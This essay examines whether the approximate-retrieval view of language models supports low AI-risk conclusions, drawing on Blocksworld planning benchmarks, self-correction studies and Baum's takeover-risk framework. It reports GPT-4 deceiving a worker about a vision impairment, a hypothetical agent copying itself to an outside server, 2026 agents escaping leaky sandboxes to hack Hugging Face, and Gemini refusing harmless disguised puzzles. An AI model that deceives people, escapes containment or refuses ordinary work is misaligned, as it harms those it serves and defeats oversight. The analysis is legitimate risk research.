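# What the approximate retrieval view of language models implies for autonomous agents and AI risk

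## What does it mean to say that language models work by approximate retrieval?

The approximate retrieval view holds that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce answers by rebuilding probable text from patterns in their training data. On this view, they do not search for solutions or test them, and their answers are not guaranteed to be exact or correct. The view's best-known advocate is Subbarao Kambhampati, who teaches computer science at Arizona State University and once headed the AAAI, a leading scientific society for AI research. His commentary *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) grew out of an earlier column for Communications of the ACM.

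The description interests people outside computer science mainly because some have drawn practical conclusions from it. Some conclude that language models cannot plan or check their own work, and so need outside checks from people or conventional software. Others go further and conclude that such models pose little danger when they act alone. These conclusions use ordinary words, especially "plan" and "check", in technical senses.

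### From predicting the next word to approximate retrieval

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It computes Pr(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁), the probability of the nth token given the n−1 tokens before it. A small program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps can produce a whole essay.

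That formula is older than modern neural networks. An n-gram model estimates it by counting. With n = 2, the model looks only at the previous word, so it counts how often "cream" follows "ice" in a body of text and turns the counts into probabilities. Longer contexts give better predictions, but the table of counts grows exponentially. Kambhampati works out its size for the original ChatGPT, which looked back over about 3,000 words, in his tutorial slides, *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, a number more than 14,000 digits long. Nearly every entry in the table would be zero, because the same 3,000-word passage almost never turns up twice.

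Training a language model replaces the table with a function. ChatGPT's function had about 175 billion adjustable numbers, far too few to store the table, so it had to approximate. Such a function treats similar passages alike, which lets it give usable probabilities to passages that never occurred in the training data. Kambhampati therefore calls language models "n-gram models on steroids".

A language model that works by approximate retrieval writes a probable continuation of a request, word by word, instead of looking up a stored record. Suppose someone wants a published article on how bees navigate. A database returns the records that match the query exactly, or nothing. A search engine returns stored pages that resemble the query, without changing them. A language model may give the title of a real article or a plausible title that belongs to no article, because nothing in its procedure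 ties the output to a stored one.

Because a language model mixes and matches, it can write a sonnet about tax law that nobody has written before, but it can also invent a reference. Kambhampati calls these the boon and the bane of the technology, and remarks that language models have almost as much trouble memorising strictly as people do. His slides also explain why the errors are hard to spot. Style is a property of a whole body of text, so a model that captures the text's statistics captures its style, but those statistics don't guarantee that any particular statement is correct. False answers are therefore as well written as true ones.

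The n-gram label, however, describes only a model's inputs and outputs, not what happens in between. Any system that turned 3,000 words into probabilities for the next word would fit the description, including one that searched for solutions internally. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, 2024) similarly argues that although engineers build and train language models on next-token prediction, reducing the models to that undersells them. It quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) collects arguments on both sides and observes that a system could beat humans at guessing the next word and still plan badly.

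*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), which holds that language models cannot plan but can help with planning, bases an argument on how the models compute. A language model spends a constant amount of time on each token, though hard problems can need far more computation than easy ones. No program can decide, for every statement and every set of axioms in first-order logic, whether the statement follows from the axioms, and programs that try may run forever. Yet a model asked for a yes or no replies just as quickly as it would to an easy question, so the paper concludes that it must be guessing. This seems right for a one-word answer. The argument is much weaker when the model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, since the total computation then grows with the length of the text. The paper replies in a footnote that adding such steps changes the nature of the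 original prompt or training. Reasoning models, which appeared a few months later, write the extra text by default.

### Planning with three blocks

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that an agent can carry out from a given starting state to reach a stated goal. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of test problems from Kambhampati's group, uses the simplest formal version, classical planning. A classical planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that hold at some moment. The domain defines the possible facts and actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Only actions change the state, and their effects are never random.

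Blocksworld is the standard toy domain. It has blocks, a table, a hand that can hold one block at a time, and four actions. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Must hold first | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X | X on the table, X clear, hand empty |
| Put down X | holding X | X on the table, X clear, hand empty | holding X |
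| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |
| Stack X on Y | holding X, Y is clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear |

In a problem with three blocks, C sits on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Gerald Sussman studied this problem in his doctoral research in the 1970s because the planning programs of the day failed on it.

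Those programs split the goal in two and dealt with the halves one after the other. Suppose we start with "A on B". We take C off A, put C on the table, pick up A and stack it on B. Now we need B on C, but B has A on top of it, so we have to undo what we just did. Suppose we start with "B on C" instead. We pick up B and stack it on C straight away, which takes two moves. But C is still sitting on A, so A is now at the bottom of a pile of three and we have to take the pile apart to get at it. Neither order works. The shortest solution mixes the two halves:

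1. Unstack C from A. The hand holds C, and A is clear.
2. Put down C. All three blocks are on the table and clear.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C. B is clear, C no longer is.
5. Pick up A. It has been clear since the first move.
6. Stack A on B. Both goal facts hold.

The first move serves "A on B", the next three build "B on C", and the last two finish "A on B".

Kambhampati distinguishes having domain knowledge from being able to assemble it into an executable plan. Domain knowledge covers what the actions are, what they require and what they do, along with the usual recipes. An executable plan must also handle all the interactions between subgoals. The advice "take C off A, put A on B, then put B on C" shows domain knowledge but is not an executable plan. It mentions only real blocks and legal kinds of move, so it looks right to a reader who skims it. The third instruction fails because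 A is by then on top of B, and the hand cannot pick up a block that has another on top.

He thinks many claims that language models can plan rest on confusing the two. The difference doesn't show in a "wedding plan" that nobody will execute line by line. It shows when people act on the text, and his example is travel guidebooks that sellers generated mostly with language models and buyers took for usable itineraries. In a version of the three-block problem on his slides, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to build the same tower from the same start without moving C. That is impossible, since A cannot move until C does. He labelled the faults in the answers as an invented specification, invented physics and an invented goal. This is one prompt to one old model, so it illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence about models in general.

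### Verifiers, reasoning models and agents

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. One for Blocksworld is easy to write. It starts with the list of facts that describe the initial state. For each action in turn, it checks the preconditions against the list and then updates the list. At the end, it checks whether the list contains the goal facts. VAL, a standard verifier, does this for any problem written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the usual notation in the field. Checking our six-step plan takes six small look-ups, but finding it took some thought, and for larger problems the search can grow enormously.

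A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer and complete if it never rejects a right one. A checker that applies the rules correctly but rejects any plan of more than five actions is sound but incomplete, because it rejects our solution. A checker that tests only whether the plan ends with "stack A on B" is unsound, because it accepts many invalid plans along with our solution. Soundness is also relative to the rules the verifier is given. If block B is glued to the table and the domain file omits the glue, VAL will accept a plan that nobody can carry out.

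"Completeness" has a second use in this literature. Kambhampati and colleagues propose pairing a language model that suggests plans with external verifiers that accept them or send back criticism, a design they call LLM-Modulo. The system's soundness comes from the verifiers, and its completeness depends on whether the model ever suggests a correct plan.

A reasoning model is a network that continues text and has had further training. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a second paper under that heading, describes the procedure. The model receives a problem, writes intermediate text and then gives an answer in a marked place. A formal checker tests the answer, and the training program adjusts the network to make text that ends in correct answers more likely. In use, the model writes intermediate text before each reply. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning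 Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati calls this text "mumblings" and regards the training as moving the checker's signal into the model's parameters.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again, whether or not the model works by approximate retrieval. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on Blocksworld in two set-ups. In the direct set-up, the model wrote a complete plan all at once. A validator accepted or rejected the plan, and after a rejection the model started again from scratch without being told what had gone wrong. In the agent set-up, the model sent a simulator one action at a time, received the new state after each, and could reset the blocks and start over.

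An agent that can act may still be unable to plan because, as Kambhampati and colleagues put it, the ability to invoke an action does not guarantee that a series of such actions achieves anything in particular. In Blocksworld, an agent could make legal moves all day, picking blocks up and putting them down, and never build the tower. It could still recover, since the hand can undo any move. Kambhampati notes in his slides that planning matters most in environments where an agent can get stuck with no way back. An agent can "blunder on" in a forgiving environment or a simulator with a reset button, but if it deletes the only copy of a file, it can't get the file back.

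Other critics doubt models' ability to act alone for reasons that do not depend on the n-gram picture. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, finds that models are still weak at planning and generalisation and wants classical, symbolic software to do that part of the work. François Chollet, who designed the ARC reasoning puzzles, described the models of 2023 and 2024 as stores of memorised program templates that prompts retrieve. If so, a model working alone would have little to draw on when it met something new. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted in Turing Post, grants that reasoning models do impressively on mathematics and coding tests but considers their robustness largely untested on tasks without clear answers, and much unsupervised work is of that kind.

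### What the claim covers

Kambhampati asks whether a model does principled reasoning, which he distinguishes from whether it can give correct answers from memory and pattern-finding. He illustrates the difference with the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it had to work the answer out. Later candidates had read the interview books, and their answers were just as correct.

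The claim is therefore about how a model produces answers, and we cannot infer from it alone which tasks the model will fail. If the training data contain a similar enough problem, retrieval will produce a working plan. Kambhampati accepts that extra training on planning problems may well improve a model's guesses, but he would attribute the improvement to memory. This makes the view hard to test by counting correct answers. In the Blocksworld experiment by Göbel and colleagues, the plans the language model found were mostly shorter than those of a classical planner that kept trying to shorten its own. They consider this consistent with recall of training data, though it could also be interpreted as skill. If both failures and unusually good plans count as signs of retrieval, accuracy cannot show whether a model is retrieving.

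Changing the names in a block-stacking problem while keeping its structure can help show whether a system relies on remembered text. If "pick up" becomes "attack" and "clear" becomes "province", the preconditions and effects still fit together as before. A planning program that works on the structure finds the same plan. A system that relies on remembered text about blocks should do worse, and GPT-4 did much worse. Reasoning models handle such renaming better, but *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Zhu, 2026) reports an automatic method for generating harsher versions that can still cut planning performance by over 70%.

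That is decent evidence that names matter more than they should. It does not show that models only retrieve, and Zhu also reports that they kept some ability to understand the disguised domains. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) found that the same reasoning models used both retrieval and reasoning to reach answers. Models trained to copy another model's outputs relied more on memory, while models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, relied more on their written reasoning. It may be more useful to ask how much a given model retrieves, and on which tasks.

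Kambhampati is surely right that nothing in next-token prediction guarantees a correct answer, but it doesn't follow that language models are unreliable. A method without a guarantee can be wrong half the time or once in ten thousand tries, and his description is compatible with either.

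## How does the argument get from retrieval to low risk?

The approximate retrieval view describes how a model produces text. Getting from there to a conclusion about danger takes several more steps, and few of the people who make the argument write them all down. It starts from three premises:

1. A language model produces its answers by approximate retrieval.
2. A system that works by approximate retrieval cannot reliably build plans or check them.
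3. A system must reliably build and check plans to do serious harm on its own.

From these it should follow that a language model acting alone poses little danger. But the systems people run contain more than a bare model, and companies keep training them. The argument therefore also needs two premises that usually go unstated:

4. What holds for the model also holds for the system built around it, including its tools, its checkers and the program that runs it in a loop.
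5. Further training does not remove the limit.

An agent trying to copy itself to a server that its owner doesn't control illustrates the claim that harm takes planning. It has to find a password, log in, move a very large file and start the copy, all before anyone notices. These steps interact, as the moves in the three-block problem do. If the agent closes the account it came in through before the file has finished moving, it can't finish copying itself.

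The argument works only if the word "reliably" appears in the claim about harm as well as in the claim about retrieval, because an agent that plans badly nine times in ten still plans well once. Whether one good plan is enough to cause harm depends on how many tries the agent gets and whether anyone notices the failures.

Renaming experiments bear on whether models retrieve at all. The other premises raise questions of their own:

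| Premise | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Retrieval cannot reliably build or check plans | Why did researchers think that language models cannot plan? Do small errors still ruin long tasks? |
| Serious harm takes reliable planning | Can harm come about without it? What have real agents done in tests and incidents? |
| The model's limit is also the system's limit | What does an outside checker add? Do tools and feedback supply the missing checks? Who can check agents at the scale they now work? |
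| The limit survives further training | Did reasoning training remove it? |

### The case from weak planning

The best-known remark connecting planning failures to risk is a joke that Kambhampati recounts in his column for Communications of the ACM. His group's results on GPT-4 came out at the height of public worry about extinction, and he and his colleagues "couldn't resist the tongue-in-cheek editorializing" that anyone could stymie a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem. In the next sentence, which begins "Humor aside", he claims only that nothing in their studies showed that GPT-4 could generate executable plans autonomously. He draws no conclusion there about how dangerous language models are.

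The joke would be bad advice if taken literally, because a rogue model with access to a standard planning program could pass the problem to that program.

People cite him in the debate about risk anyway. Seth Baum's *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024) lists him among the critics of the idea that language models might take over the world, and cites him again as evidence that they plan badly. Baum works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and his article in *Risk Analysis* is the fullest published version of the low-risk argument. Baum defines a takeover catastrophe as AI systems gaining control of the world, so that people can no longer shut them down, and then using that control disastrously. One system might do this quickly, or people might hand more and more of the economy to many connected systems until they can't take it back.

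Baum collects seven characteristics that earlier writers thought such systems might need, the first six from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and compares each with the models of the time.

| Characteristic | What the systems would do | What Baum found in the models of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raise their own abilities, for instance by getting more computing power or rewriting their code | Some self-improvement in narrow areas such as coding problems, while human-run industrial research drove the large gains |
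| Strategizing | Form plans for distant goals against intelligent opponents | Poor results on basic tasks |
| Social manipulation | Get people and institutions to help, knowingly or not | Real promise: GPT-4 reportedly claimed a vision impairment so that a worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it |
| Hacking | Exploit security flaws despite human opposition | Useful tools for human hackers, short of running operations alone |
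| Technology research | Lead the development of new technologies | Useful tools for human scientists, prone to inventing false science |
| Economic productivity | Earn money, or automate so much that people become unnecessary | Some promise, with unreliable output and loss-making businesses |
| Dangerous goals | Pursue aims whose achievement would mean catastrophe | Unclear |

Baum's formula for the risk of a takeover catastrophe is R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7). P_T is the probability that the systems are able to take over, which depends on the first six characteristics, their abilities. P_K is the probability that a catastrophe follows if they are able, which depends on their goals. Because the formula multiplies the two, a tiny P_T makes R tiny, however bad the goals are. Baum doesn't specify how the six abilities combine, since strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example,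 a system that can persuade an employee to reveal a password needs less skill at hacking.

He calls the models' difficulty with strategizing their most prominent gap and finds it hard to imagine a takeover without that ability. But some of his evidence has little to do with strategy. In one example, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, and it offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". This shows that the model had trouble looking ahead while it wrote, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent could outmanoeuvre people who are trying to stop it.

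Baum also uses the retrieval view to interpret the alarming finding that models wrote about wanting to avoid being shut off or to gain resources. He points out that a model might write this because its training data contain similar text. This is a fair point about what models write, but it is less reassuring once a model has tools, because an agent can act on an aim copied from its training data as well as on one of its own.

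Baum concludes that the probability that the models of that time could take over was "low—perhaps very low". He doesn't put it at zero because testers might have missed some abilities, nobody has studied exhaustively what a takeover requires, and a model might hide what it can do. He therefore recommends monitoring models for growth in the abilities on his list, so that a clear warning sign could trigger measures such as a halt to further research. Monitoring has to start early because a takeover would probably be irreversible. He doesn't think that models like those of 2024 justify extreme steps such as a worldwide ban backed by military force, which could raise the risk of nuclear war.

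One ability on Baum's list is carrying out cyber operations. In 2024 he judged that language models would need additional capabilities to do this alone, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). By Baum's method this is a warning sign, though attacking one company is far easier than outwitting everybody.

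### From the model to the system

Noah Smith, an economics writer, reached a reassuring conclusion without relying on the claim that language models plan poorly. In Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he considered the ways humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots, and found no plausible way for a language model to cause any of them. Language models only talk, he wrote, and only when someone tells them to. They couldn't break into a bank's systems unless engineers built and trained them to. They could probably teach a terrorist to make a weapon, but the terrorist could also learn this through a determined search of the published literature.

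Three years later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he explained what he had missed. He still thinks he was right about chatbots, but a chatbot is just a user interface, and people can put the underlying language model to many other uses. Computer code is a kind of language, and models had learned to write it and to complete whole programming jobs. His chief worry now is that a terrorist might get an AI system to design lethal viruses and hack automated laboratories into making them. He doesn't know whether this is possible, and he still considers extermination by robots unlikely in the near future.

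Smith had taken the limits of one product for limits of the technology. People who argue that the risk is low do the same when they draw conclusions about agents from tests of a bare model. Kambhampati's work doesn't support that step, since he designed LLM-Modulo so that the whole system could do what the model alone can't. Baum rejects the step. He notes that researchers had already combined language models with planning algorithms to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, and with chemistry software to carry out chemical tasks. If the language model supplies the persuasion and another program supplies the strategy, the combination might have abilities that neither has alone. Baum thinks language models may contribute to takeover risk mainly as parts of such larger systems.

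Looking at the whole system can also make someone less worried. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, told Forlini that he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents. He said that the agents did exactly what people had asked and that they escaped because their sandboxes, the closed computing environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents entirely preventable.

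He may be right about the sandboxes, but this is an argument about engineering and oversight, and it doesn't depend on the agents being bad at planning. If a leaky sandbox is enough for an agent to get out and break into another company, people's safety depends on the quality of the sandbox. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* makes a similar reply to people who dismissed the Hugging Face attack, arguing that the companies are responsible for what their models do and don't fully control those models.

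The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts the evidence that the agents were plotting. OpenAI had looked for signs of plotting in the text that its models write before they answer. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport objects that this text doesn't necessarily reflect how a model reached its output, and that models sometimes invent plausible reasoning. This is a good reason to be careful in judging what the agents intended, but it doesn't change what they did to Hugging Face's systems.

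### Will the limit last?

Baum is much less sure about future models than about those he examined. He cites a 2021 study that found experts divided over whether deep learning, the pattern-finding technique behind language models, could produce human-level machine intelligence. Language models had also shown abilities that nobody predicted. He sketches the risk as a curve that rises as models get larger and eventually levels off, drawn by hand to show how little anyone knows about its shape. He thinks the risk will probably stay low because deep learning seems to have fundamental limits, but that the opposite view deserves some nontrivial probability.

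Many AI researchers share his doubts about deep learning. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed by the AAAI thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The AAAI's list of weaknesses included long-term planning. But carrying out a harmful plan requires much less than general intelligence. The question was also about scaling up, whereas reasoning models came from a different kind of training.

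The forum post *These are my reasons to worry less about loss of control* also argues for a lasting limit, even if better reliability makes language-model agents work properly. Its author expects their intelligence to top out at about the level of a smart human, too low to invent the kind of new science, such as nanobots, that could give an AI system a decisive advantage. The post adds that improving the underlying model would take weeks to months of new training and a lot of computing power, so people would probably know about it and agree to it. The author is also reassured that people building advanced AI now mostly try to build models that won't take over, whereas five years earlier some were content for AI to do so if it had good values.

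The author puts the probability of a takeover by such agents above zero but now worries more about some other kind of AI that overcomes the limits of language models. One commenter disputes the ceiling, arguing that language models' abilities are uneven, since they already reached gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but have trouble with long contexts. The author agrees that the abilities are uneven but doubts that all of them will rise above the level a takeover needs. Neither offers a way to measure that level. The post describes language models as more like imitators than independent thinkers, but the ceiling is a forecast based on how they seem to be developing and does not follow from next-token prediction.

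LeCun has come close to inferring low risk from retrieval. Park (박, 2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. Apart from mathematics and software development, he said, it reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated. He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He also expects gradual progress in many fields, which in his view rules out the sudden arrival of an AI system that dominates humanity.

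The exception for software matters a lot because an agent acts on the world mostly by writing and running code. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun explains that predicting the next word works well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information about the physical world is much less predictable. Smith adds that code is easier to learn than other languages because a program can check whether the code works. He thinks the most important advance since his first essay was reinforcement learning with verifiers, the kind of training that produced reasoning models. If he is right, the limit weakened first in software, where agents can do the most without a body.

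LeCun would still be optimistic about AI risk even if language models turned out to plan well. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for Scientific American, argues that AI has no survival instinct, and so no urge to dominate, because it never had to evolve. At an event summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expected human-level AI within five to ten years, probably from a different design. He thinks engineers will make such systems safe by construction by giving them objectives and built-in guardrails, and he compares the task to making aircraft safe. Because his optimism rests mostly on these other arguments, it is weak evidence that the retrieval view implies low risk.

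### Doubting the models and still expecting harm

The same doubts about language models can lead to the opposite conclusion. While still at Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times, in *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*, that language models cannot reason or plan hierarchically, which means breaking a large goal into smaller ones. He also called them "intrinsically unsafe" because they answer accurately only if they have had the right training data. On this view, a retriever's mistakes are dangerous, at least for anyone who relies on it.

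Gary Marcus gave this point much more weight in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He agreed with LeCun that language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and he didn't expect machines to improve themselves rapidly any time soon. But he worried about MAI risk, the risk from "mediocre AI" that is unreliable but widely used and connected to the outside world. He gave the example of Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software. He argued that the critical variable is power, which in practice often means access, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

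This directly challenges the premise that serious harm takes reliable planning, but it does not refute it for every kind of harm. Nearly all of Marcus's examples involve criminals or terrorists who use a model and can do the planning themselves. Someone could accept all of these examples and still think that an agent acting alone would fail. His point about access applies to agents acting alone too, since an agent with permission to change an important system can damage it with one bad action.

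Marcus has distinguished extinction from other harms. In an AFP interview published in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he said he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete, and worried more about systems that people don't control very well. When agents broke out of their makers' control in 2026, he blamed the companies, as LeCun did. On PBS's *artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, he accused them of arrogance for not spending enough time talking to cybersecurity firms. Both men agree that the engineering was bad, but only Marcus had worried from the start about poor control over unreliable systems.

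### Three conclusions that people run together

"Low risk" can mean that today's models are safe, that all future language models are safe, or that people should pay more attention to other risks. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The claim that today's models are safe is about specific systems at a specific date. Baum defended a version of it for 2024 models, and only for the risk of AI takeover. He counted misinformation, biased text and help with dangerous research among the real problems those models posed. His evidence doesn't apply to agents built on models released two years later, so someone would have to repeat the comparison for them.

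The claim that all future language models are safe depends on the limit persisting through every kind of further training, and none of the sources shows that it will. Even the forum post, which argues that language models have a natural ceiling, does not rule out an AI takeover. Smith's 2023 title comes closest to claiming that all future language models are safe, but he has since said that he should have written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs".

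Whether to address other risks first is a question about priorities. The Brookings commentary recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent harms, but it also says that society must eventually face existential risk if companies want to build general intelligence. Baum argues that even if experts agreed the risk of a catastrophe was minimal, it could still be worth analysing, because the experts might be wrong and the losses would be enormous. Marcus is wary of ranking the risks, and points out that doctors still work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer.

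## Why was it thought that language models cannot plan or check their own plans?

The premise that language models cannot reliably build or check plans rests mainly on experiments that Kambhampati's group ran between 2022 and 2024. The group chose problems that are easy to understand but have exact rules, so that a program could check every answer. It wanted to avoid tasks like the wedding plan, where nobody carries out the answer line by line.

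### Testing models on blocks and packages

PlanBench uses the kinds of problems found in the International Planning Competition, a contest for conventional planning programs. Besides Blocksworld, it includes Logistics, where trucks move packages within cities and aeroplanes move them between cities. A program generates random problems in PDDL and translates them into English with templates. The model receives the rules, usually one solved example, and a new problem. Another program translates the model's answer back into PDDL, and VAL checks it.

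In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on several related tasks and on 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 moves.

| What GPT-4 had to do | Correct |
|---|---|
| Find a plan for a new problem | 34% |
| Find the cheapest plan | 33% |
| Judge whether a plan works and, if not, name a fault | 59% |
| Give the position of the blocks after a list of moves | 32% |
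| Make a new plan after something unexpected happens | 48% |
| Extend the pattern of the example to a new problem | 28% |
| Solve a problem that needs only the opening moves of the example | 65% |
| Solve the example again, with the goal facts in a different order | 77% |

GPT-4 did best where it could copy, but it still failed nearly a quarter of the time on the last task, where the right answer was already in the prompt. InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model, solved 7% of the new problems and 78% of the problems with a reordered goal, so nearly all of its success came from repeating a plan in the prompt.

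The group's best-known figure comes from a companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), which reports that on average only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached their goals. Results varied widely between types of problem. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 Blocksworld problems and 28 of 200 Logistics problems, but almost none of the Blocksworld problems with changed names. Older models did much worse on Blocksworld, where GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, solved 37 problems and GPT-3 solved 6.

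To help GPT-4, the researchers showed it an example plan that gave, for every move, the position before it, the reason it was legal and the position after it, and asked it to write its own plan in the same way. It solved 214 problems instead of 206. When they gave it the problems in PDDL, to remove any ambiguity in the English, it solved only 75. Fine-tuning GPT-3 (training it further) on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems raised its score from 6 to 122. The researchers considered this a limited effect. A score of 20% is poor for such a simple domain, but it is twenty times GPT-3's original score.

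They then marked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans more generously. In the most generous version, they ignored every precondition and every fact that a move makes false, so a plan passed if it contained, in any order, a move that brought about each missing goal fact. About 39% of the plans still failed. Reordering the moves would not have fixed these plans, because they left out moves that the goal required.

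For comparison, 50 people each tried one of the 600 problems after seeing an example. Thirty-nine (78%) found a plan that worked, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. A sample this small gives only a rough baseline, but the gap between 78% and GPT-4's 34% is too large to be chance. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4, because people could think first, while the standard prompt stopped where the plan should begin, so the model had to write its first move straight away.

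### The same problems under other names

The group changed the names in the Blocksworld problems to find out how much GPT-4's score depended on remembered text about blocks. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had introduced this test at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs could handle any domain.

In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A block on the table is a "planet", a clear block is a "province" and an empty hand is "harmony". If A sits on B, A "craves" B. The prompt explains all the rules in these terms. The six-step solution to our three-block problem becomes "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B".

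*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reports results for ten language models without reasoning training. Seven of them solved at least a third of the plain problems when the prompt contained no example. The table shows how many problems each of the seven solved out of 600.

| System | Plain names, no example | Changed names, no example | Changed names, one example |
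|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 26 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 205 | 0 | 15 |
| Fast Downward (a conventional planner) | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem in both versions, since its search doesn't depend on names. The language models' scores collapsed, and the group concluded that GPT-4 had probably solved the plain problems by matching patterns rather than by reasoning.

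However, the ordinary meanings of words such as "attack" and "pain" might have misled the models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any of the disguised problems on the grounds that a reply would be harmful, and the researchers left it out of the results for the disguised version. To test whether misleading meanings were to blame, the 2023 study also used random strings of letters and digits as names. GPT-4 solved 12 of these problems, compared with 26 when the names were misleading words, so the meanings can't be the main cause.

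The English prompts also differ in style. The plain version states its rules in ordinary sentences ("I can only put down a block that I am holding"), while the disguised version lists facts that must be true before each action, which might make it harder to follow. The PDDL prompts have the same form in both versions, and without an example GPT-4 still solved 106 of the plain problems and only 3 of the disguised ones, so the names do seem to be what matters.

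It is harder to tell whether the models couldn't plan or couldn't cope with the extra work of tracking a strange vocabulary. Valmeekam and colleagues tried to settle this by including a translation into ordinary Blocksworld terms in the prompt. They expected this to close much of the gap if the models could combine translating with planning, but GPT-4 reached only 10%. When GPT-4 wrote out the position before and after every move, it solved 54 of the disguised problems, which is only 9% but twice as many as when it didn't. This suggests that part of the difficulty came from having to answer without written working. The researchers also didn't test people on the disguised problems, and people would probably score below 78% on them.

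The models of the time needed familiar wording to succeed, but it was not enough. GPT-4 solved only 14% of the Logistics problems, even though they are about trucks, aeroplanes and packages.

### Asking a model to correct itself

A model that often guesses wrong might still be useful if it could recognise its mistakes. In 2023, several widely cited papers reported that language models improved their answers by criticising and revising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these experiments had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Answers that were already right were never revised, so revision could not lower the model's accuracy.

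Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois repeated the procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the answer key, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds without it. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key and fell to 89.0% without it. GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

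The largest fall came on a multiple-choice test of common sense, where one round of review cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in this test often look relevant, so a request to find problems, which assumes that there are some, may be enough to make the model switch answers. GPT-4 Turbo did much better with more neutral requests. When the researchers asked it to verify its mathematics answers and explain, its score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question out of 200. The evidence that unaided review didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm, at least for the better models.

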